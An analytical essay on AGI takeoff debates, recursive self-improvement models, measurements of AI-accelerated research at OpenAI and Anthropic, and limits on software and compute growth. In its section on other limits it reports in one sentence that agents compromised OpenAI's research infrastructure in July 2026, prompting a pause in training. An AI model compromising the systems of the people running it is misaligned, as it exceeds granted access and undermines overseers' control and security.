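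Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 champion, and the new method to AlphaGo itself. The older programs were good but had the wrong design. Greenblatt points out that the comparison suggests a different future from the one Byrnes describes. LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then overtake them using vast computing resources. The change would be dramatic, but it wouldn't happen in a basement or in a world much like today's.

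### The search for a slow ingredient

Christiano's work suggests a more general objection. Speed, size and copying can make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so developers will use them before AI reaches human level, and not all of them will be left to produce a jump afterwards. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that if takeoff is gradual, something must be slow to improve, and it must let the method do impressive work while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, but he can't think of anything that fits.

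Greenblatt suggests that the first version might be inefficient, needing a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would have to reduce this gradually. Byrnes expects help from what he calls a neuroscience overhang. Once people understood the brain's method in outline, 100,000 existing papers would make sense, and engineers could look up the tricks they were missing.

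The history of LLMs seems to support Greenblatt, because a long series of improvements has made them cheaper to train. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says this picture is somewhat misleading. As far as it is true, he attributes it to the way LLMs rely on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect of a brain-like AGI. He may be right, but there is no brain-like AGI to test this on, and most complicated technologies have needed a lot of refinement after they first worked.

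Slow feedback from the real world might also limit how quickly an AI learns, though it would delay mastering farming far more than mastering mathematics or programming.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks before a larger group has built powerful AI. He gives a 10% chance to a smaller jump, a sudden advance worth at least two years of normal progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also considers the huge investment in AI to be evidence against the small-team scenario, by a factor of about two, because such investment would be expected if takeoff were gradual but not if it were sudden. Someone who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff should therefore now be about 82% sure.

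### How long the wait for a new method might be

People who think that LLMs can't become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander disputed this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He asks how far back in the history of AI one would have to go to find a technology that both LLMs and AGI would build on. He argues that because the brain is a neural network, AGI will very likely be one too, and will probably use deep learning. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say that AI research went wrong with LLMs. If so, the missing advance might be about as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

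To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance was *t* years ago, one version of the rule gives the probability of waiting more than *r* further years as

*t* / (*t* + *r*)

The chance that the wait is over is 50% when *r* equals *t*, and 25% when *r* is a third of *t*. The first two rows of the table use Alexander's dates. The third row applies the same rule to the search for a single cortical algorithm, counting from Mountcastle's proposal.

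| Starting point | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Mountcastle's proposal (1978) | 48 | 16 years | 48 years |

Lindy's law gives very different answers depending on what one counts. Alexander counts the time between successes in AI, while the third row counts the time spent on a search that hasn't yet succeeded. His estimate also assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs, but AGI might need two or three. He notes that the wait could also be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will increasingly contribute. He is right in his modest conclusion that even someone certain that LLMs won't become AGI can't rule out AGI by the early 2030s.

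Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new method could come soon, but disagree about what would follow. Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. The data centres now exist, so a new method could use them almost at once. He expects companies to switch only when LLMs stop improving. After a few months of confusion, progress would continue from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate. Byrnes expects the new method to start far behind LLMs, unnoticed, and then to pass them in one leap. Alexander's version is more plausible if large companies develop the method, since they would have little reason to switch until it beat their existing products.

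### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In June 2025, Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that nobody could solve despite every incentive. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers dates from 1859 and carried a million-dollar prize. He didn't know whether billions of dollars of effort would have produced a proof. He added that a problem could be this hard and still have a short, elegant solution.

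Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's LLM. An unreleased version of Claude had tried the problem that summer and failed, though it made progress on a related one, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October to 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to last until 2035, and that a month before the proof the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

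The proof doesn't yet look simple. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed the original version, which is about 17 million lines of code in a language that lets a computer check every step. Five days after the original's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, so line counts exaggerate the difficulty. But Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen steps to the computer. A problem that looked impossible turned out to have a solution that machines could shorten very quickly. That is some encouragement for people who hope to find a compact account of the cortex, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

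The proof is stronger evidence about LLMs. Byrnes had predicted that they would help find the next AI method only as search engines and programming tools do, and would never become researchers comparable to people. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him towards the end, and he has a limited command of some of the mathematics involved. No search engine has made a comparable contribution, so this part of Byrnes's prediction now looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

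His claim that LLMs can't become AGI is harder to test. In June 2026, before the proof, he added a note to an older post in which he had written about LLMs reaching a "plateau". He stood by the post but regretted that word. Chess engines keep getting better, he explained, but they will never take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, they would stay at 50% forever. He thinks LLMs may similarly keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

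On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be the same kind of result as computer chess, only more impressive. Byrnes argued that summer that LLMs absorb the ideas people have built up over centuries and add comparatively little, whereas AlphaZero built its understanding of Go from nothing. The proof does combine tools mathematicians already had. They will be better able to judge how much of it is new once they have digested it. If they have to learn a large body of unfamiliar concepts to follow it, as a student does over years of study, Byrnes's account of LLMs will be hard to defend.

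If a claim can survive any particular success, it needs some other test that could prove it wrong. Byrnes gives one in his original post, where he doubts that an LLM will ever write a business plan, found the company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That would take years of learning from events, and no computer could check each step. The Riemann proof took weeks, and a computer could check all of it. The proof therefore shows that LLMs can do creative work of the highest difficulty under those conditions, but not how well they would do without them.

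The search for the cortex's algorithm falls somewhere between mathematics and business in how easily results can be checked. A computer can run a proposed algorithm and score it on small tasks, but a good score doesn't show that the algorithm would grow into an AGI. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if LLMs found the algorithm, because he is concerned with what would happen afterwards. But a discovery by LLMs would affect his estimate of 5 to 25 years, which assumes that people will do most of the searching.

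## Brain facts and the speed and limits of self-improving AI

AI systems already do part of the research behind their successors, without copying the way the cortex learns. How fast this feedback could become depends mainly on how much progress each unit of research yields and on the supply of chips. Facts about the brain are more relevant to the total improvement possible.

### Three feedback loops

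In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research group Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways to use computing power once a model is running. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips.

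A better training method can be used in the next experiment the same day, but new chips and chip factories take years to design and build. An explosion that needed only the software loop could happen on existing chips. If it needed all three loops, people would have time to notice the factories and power stations being built.

### A model of the software loop

Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much a given chip can do with it, and let *I* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. In a simple model,

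*S* = *I*^*r*

so each doubling of *I* multiplies *S* by 2^*r*. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research per year. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* · *S* = *k* · *I*^*r*

where *k* is a constant. After *I* has doubled, the next doubling needs twice as much research, but research now arrives 2^*r* times as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

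2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1−*r*)

times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2 this is 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With *r* = 0.7 it is 1.23, so each takes 23% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth | Tenth | All ten together | Software level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096 times higher |
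| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | 1,024 times higher |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 6.5 years | 30 years | 128 times higher |

At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, though in reality *r* would fall as software approached its limits. At *r* = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Comparing how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative research has grown gives a rough estimate of *r*. Alexander's review of the biological anchors found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. If cumulative research grew 2.5-fold a year over the same period, *r* is log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. If it grew 4.8-fold, *r* is 0.7. Companies don't publish their research totals, and it isn't obvious what to count in them.

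In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to include both an explosion and a gradual slowdown. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers, unusually, keep public records of their tests, but Stockfish is a much narrower program than an LLM.

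### Experiments need chips

The model leaves out the fact that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips that better software doesn't supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 · *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, whether from people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *C* stays the same, ten times as much labour gives only 3.5 times as much progress.

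In the software loop, this replaces *r* with 0.55*r* in the equation for d*I*/d*t*. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1.8. With *r* = 1.2, progress that would have accelerated under the original equation instead slows, and each doubling takes 27% longer than the last. The objection is strongest against estimates of *r* that count only people's work as research, because some of the past gains came from having more chips to experiment on.

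Better software can also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, twice as many if each test model takes half the computation to train. This helps with ideas that show their value in small models, but some ideas work only at the scale of the largest training runs, and testing those still takes a lot of computation.

A stronger version of the objection assumes that one kind of work can't substitute for another. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, considers a researcher who spends half the time on coding and half on other work. If every project needs both in fixed proportion, even instant, free coding can at most double the number of projects. Real researchers can substitute to some extent, for instance by quickly trying many ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, but the extra ideas will usually be worse.

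### What agents do at OpenAI

The most detailed figures on how much AI research AI can do come from OpenAI, which is itself an AI developer. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the coding agents its research staff use. In October, these agents completed on their own an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

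Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines figures from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
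| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI warns that this may have changed as the models improved. The agents have improved by more than the figures show if researchers now hand over harder work, and by less if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

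OpenAI's staff clearly find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. These answers may overstate how much the agents add to progress, because people would miss any tool they had built their work around.

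People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said a main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

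An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), found that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. It also noted that the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents were not the only possible cause. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

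The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, measures progress more directly than the amount of activity does. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% faster, but the two periods overlap, which makes any recent acceleration look smaller.

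### Outside measurements

The strongest outside evidence concerns Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that AI research there has sped up considerably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

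METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR acknowledged that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change.

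In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled progress by itself. Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment. Capability grows through better software and larger training runs. If software used to supply half of that growth, doubling the growth rate without extra training compute requires software progress to be three times as fast. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

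Labour must increase further to sustain the new pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one day. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

Tadepalli suggests that part of the acceleration came from extra chips for experiments, which a company has good reason to buy when its researchers become more productive. METR excluded training compute as the cause, but experiments are a separate use. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles software progress, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain. Any hiring would account for some of the other 55%. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. This matters for a software explosion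 because a company can't increase its supply of chips by improving its algorithms.

Staff members' own reports are a weak check on such calculations. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new data as unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too low. Some participants ran several agents at once, so the team couldn't tell how long each task took.

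METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which every participant used AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. After about 4.4 hours, people with Fable 5 had matched what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from replacing one model with another. However, the task had a clear numerical goal, and nobody had to decide whether the script was worth improving.

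Outsiders also have trouble testing AI models as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that publicly available models are getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. By his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can grade, and such tasks tend to be better defined than research.

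These measurements suggest that a substantial speed-up is likely, but its size is uncertain. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But we can't infer *r* from a single doubling of the pace, because progress can accelerate while AI takes over more of the work, even if *r* is below 1. Once AI does nearly all of the work, further acceleration depends on the returns to research and on chips.

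### Which weaknesses resemble missing human abilities

Research judgement is the clearest candidate. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging data, code and scientific writing. People develop this judgement from a few slow and expensive results and keep it for years, which requires data efficiency and continual learning. LLMs are weak at both. But judgement is also hard to score automatically, so agents may have had little training in it. One of OpenAI's pretraining specialists was not at all confident that people would keep their advantage for long.

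The 25% success rate on code for running finished models is harder to interpret. A new engineer might need months to learn a company's private systems and would then remember them, while an agent with frozen weights has to work them out again from files and notes. The agent may therefore fail because it lacks continual learning. But the code may also be difficult to test, or people may delegate only the hardest parts. A useful experiment would compare agents' work in their first and tenth weeks on the same system, with the same weights and full access to their notes. If they kept making the same mistakes, the lack of continual learning would be the likely cause.

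A careful person often senses when a result looks too good to be true, and checks for mistakes even if the work seems finished. AI agents could get better at this through ordinary training if companies rewarded them for catching errors, so it is too early to conclude that they need a mechanism from the brain.

Other limits would also apply to a perfect copy of a human researcher. A long training run takes just as long no matter who starts it, and chips for experiments are scarce for everyone. People may also hold research back on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it improved security.

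### How far software could improve

Facts about the brain enter most directly when Forethought estimates how much better software could become. It measures the distance in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The calculation starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime of learning and proceeds in three steps:

1. GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, if its lead over GPT-4 matched GPT-4's lead over GPT-2.
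2. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would need 10^5 times as much computation as a person to learn. Software could therefore improve by about 5 orders of magnitude before it matched the brain.
3. The brain isn't the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden estimate another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above it, which makes 9 to 15 in all, with a midpoint of 12.

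The first number is already out of date, because GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at almost 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times less than Forethought assumed. This reduces the gap to the brain from 5 orders of magnitude to 3, and the midpoint of the total from 12 to 10. Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain changes the gap by another 2 orders of magnitude.

| A lifetime of learning (FLOP) | Gap to Forethought's GPT-6 | Gap to GPT-6 Astra |
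|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7 orders of magnitude | 5 |
| 10^24 | 5 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 1 |

A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes equal value for each operation. If OpenAI trained the same design for a hundred times longer, the estimated room for improvement would grow by two orders of magnitude, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. Comparing totals ignores that the extra training would presumably make the model more capable, so the added operations wouldn't be wasted.

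A better starting point would be the computation that present methods need to produce a machine as capable as a person at everything. If that were 10^30 FLOP, software could improve by 6 orders of magnitude before it equalled the brain. If present methods could never produce such a machine, the ratio would be undefined. Astra's example doesn't settle the matter, because it knows far more than any person but lacks some abilities that ordinary people have. Forethought itself calls the figure rough and notes that GPT-6's operations might be more or less useful than a brain's.

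Better use of time is one of several sources of the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude above the brain. Ten thousand hours of concentrated study is about 1/28 of the billion seconds a young adult has lived, so a machine could save 1.4 orders of magnitude by skipping the rest if none of it were useful. But the rest includes learning to see, talk and understand other people, without which a student would get little from a textbook.

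Forethought describes the brain as undertrained, which suggests another way that a machine might use less computation. A young adult's brain has 10^14 synapses and a billion seconds of experience, or 100,000 synapses for each second. Hoffmann's work on language models suggests that a smaller network trained on more data can reach the same skill with less computation. This may not hold for brains, whose many synapses might be the reason they learn from so little data. If so, a machine could reduce computation or data, but perhaps not both.

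Evolution also had to work within the limits of cells, energy and birth, and it searched without foresight. People differ widely in ability even though their brains are much alike, which suggests that the usual design is not the best one. These are good reasons to think the brain can be improved on, but they don't show by how much. Davidson and Houlden's separate upper estimates add up to as much as 14 orders of magnitude. They used 10 because the total seemed extreme and some of the savings might overlap.

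Using the brain as a measured reference therefore accounts for only about 3 orders of magnitude of the room for improvement, based on Astra's figure. Most of the rest depends on judgements about how much better than a brain a learner could be.

### Separate limits for chips and energy

Forethought estimates the limits on hardware without relying on the brain. It expects the energy efficiency of chips to improve about 200-fold with the present kind of technology. Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing information, allows a larger improvement. If each operation erases about 10 bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is about three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) today's roughly 10^13. Conventional chips may never get close to this limit, but reversible computers might exceed it.

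Energy is the constraint on chip production. Forethought estimated that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

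AI has since used up part of that room for growth. The world's AI chips would draw roughly 30 gigawatts, almost 0.9% of average electricity output, so raising that share to between 10 and 30% now means growth of about 12 to 35 times rather than 100. The correction is small compared with 5 orders of magnitude, but it affects the growth that could come soonest, before large solar farms are built in deserts.

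| Loops involved | Total room for improvement (Forethought) |
|---|---|
| Software only | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | About 18 |
| All three, with energy captured on Earth | About 23 |
| All three, with all the sun's energy | About 32 |

### A high ceiling and a fast approach

AI could have a lot of room to improve and still improve slowly. In the simple software model, if the first doubling of research again takes a year and *r* stays constant, the time needed to reach a given level of software depends far more on *r* than on the level.

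| Improvement in software | Time if *r* = 1.2 | Time if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 5.3 years | 79 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 7.6 years | About 600,000 years |

Two people could therefore agree with Forethought that software could become a trillion times better and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Even a ceiling of a thousandfold improvement, equal to about six years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate, could bring enormous changes if AI reached it within a few years.

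The ceiling does matter at the end of an explosion. As the best ideas run out, *r* has to fall, so a low ceiling would stop the acceleration early. But we can't work out the present value of *r* by measuring the brain, because *r* describes how hard it is for researchers to get from one level of learning efficiency to the next, and the brain shows just that one such level is physically possible.

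### AI that speeds up neuroscience

There is also a less direct loop, in which AI helps scientists understand the brain, their findings improve AI, and the better AI helps them further.

In the software model, a major discovery about how the cortex learns could set off a long burst of progress even if self-improvement couldn't sustain itself. The discovery would appear as a sudden jump in *S*. Suppose it made software a thousand times better, enough to close the gap between Astra and a human lifetime of learning. With *r* = 0.7, research would at first go a thousand times faster and then gradually slow down. After 4.3 years, it would be back to its old pace of one doubling a year, and software would have improved another ten-million-fold.

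That result depends on unlimited experiments. If progress instead follows Greenblatt's formula with a fixed supply of chips, the burst lasts under two years and adds only a 75-fold improvement. The first figure also rests on the generous assumption that software a thousand times more efficient does a thousand times as much useful research. Even without any feedback, the original jump is large enough to matter, as in Byrnes's argument for takeoff without self-improvement.

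So far, AI agents in brain science mostly handle literature and data. *BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of six agents for this work. A lead agent divides a question among the others, which search the literature, design studies, write and run code, draft reports and check the drafts for invented claims. They can consult an index of 7,233 neuroscience books and papers and a library of 72 research methods. On a small set of tests, the system did about as well as leading general-purpose agents, at lower cost.

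The checking agent is there because such systems make up results, drift from the question and write so fluently that their errors are hard to notice. It searches the session records for evidence of each number, file and citation in a draft, then marks the claim as confirmed, unverified or disputed. This can catch an invented number but not a badly designed experiment. Li and colleagues add that much of a laboratory's expertise is never published, so language models cannot learn it from papers. The researchers keep a human expert involved throughout.

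Other agents already track animals' movements in video and analyse the results, process brain scans, interpret brain signals, or propose and test models of human behaviour. LLMs can also predict some findings. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with the result changed. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for the neuroscientists. Such predictions might help scientists choose experiments, but a model trained on published papers may do worst on the surprising results that would overturn current ideas.

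These systems can shorten the time between collecting data and understanding it, but they can't make a mouse learn faster. An experiment on lasting memory may take months, and preparing brain tissue for a microscope takes weeks. If such waiting takes up 60% of a project and AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

Better choices of experiment could help more. Suppose scientists have a thousand possible rules for how synapses change, and each round of animal experiments takes three months. If each round eliminates 20 candidates, going through them all takes 50 rounds, or over 12 years. If AI designs experiments that eliminate half of the remaining candidates each round, it takes about ten rounds, or two and a half years. More laboratories could shorten this further by running experiments side by side, except where the design of one depends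 on the result of another. Some experiments need tools that don't exist yet, such as sensors for most of the brain's neuromodulators.

Engineers may not have to wait for proof of how the brain works. They can program each candidate learning rule and test whether it learns well, which might take hours instead of months. A rule that works is useful even if no animal uses it. Byrnes expects that once somebody understands the outline, they will find many of the necessary details in the existing neuroscience literature. If he is right, AI agents that read and write code could repeat this process quickly. If the missing facts are not in any paper, the process can go no faster than the experiments needed to find them.
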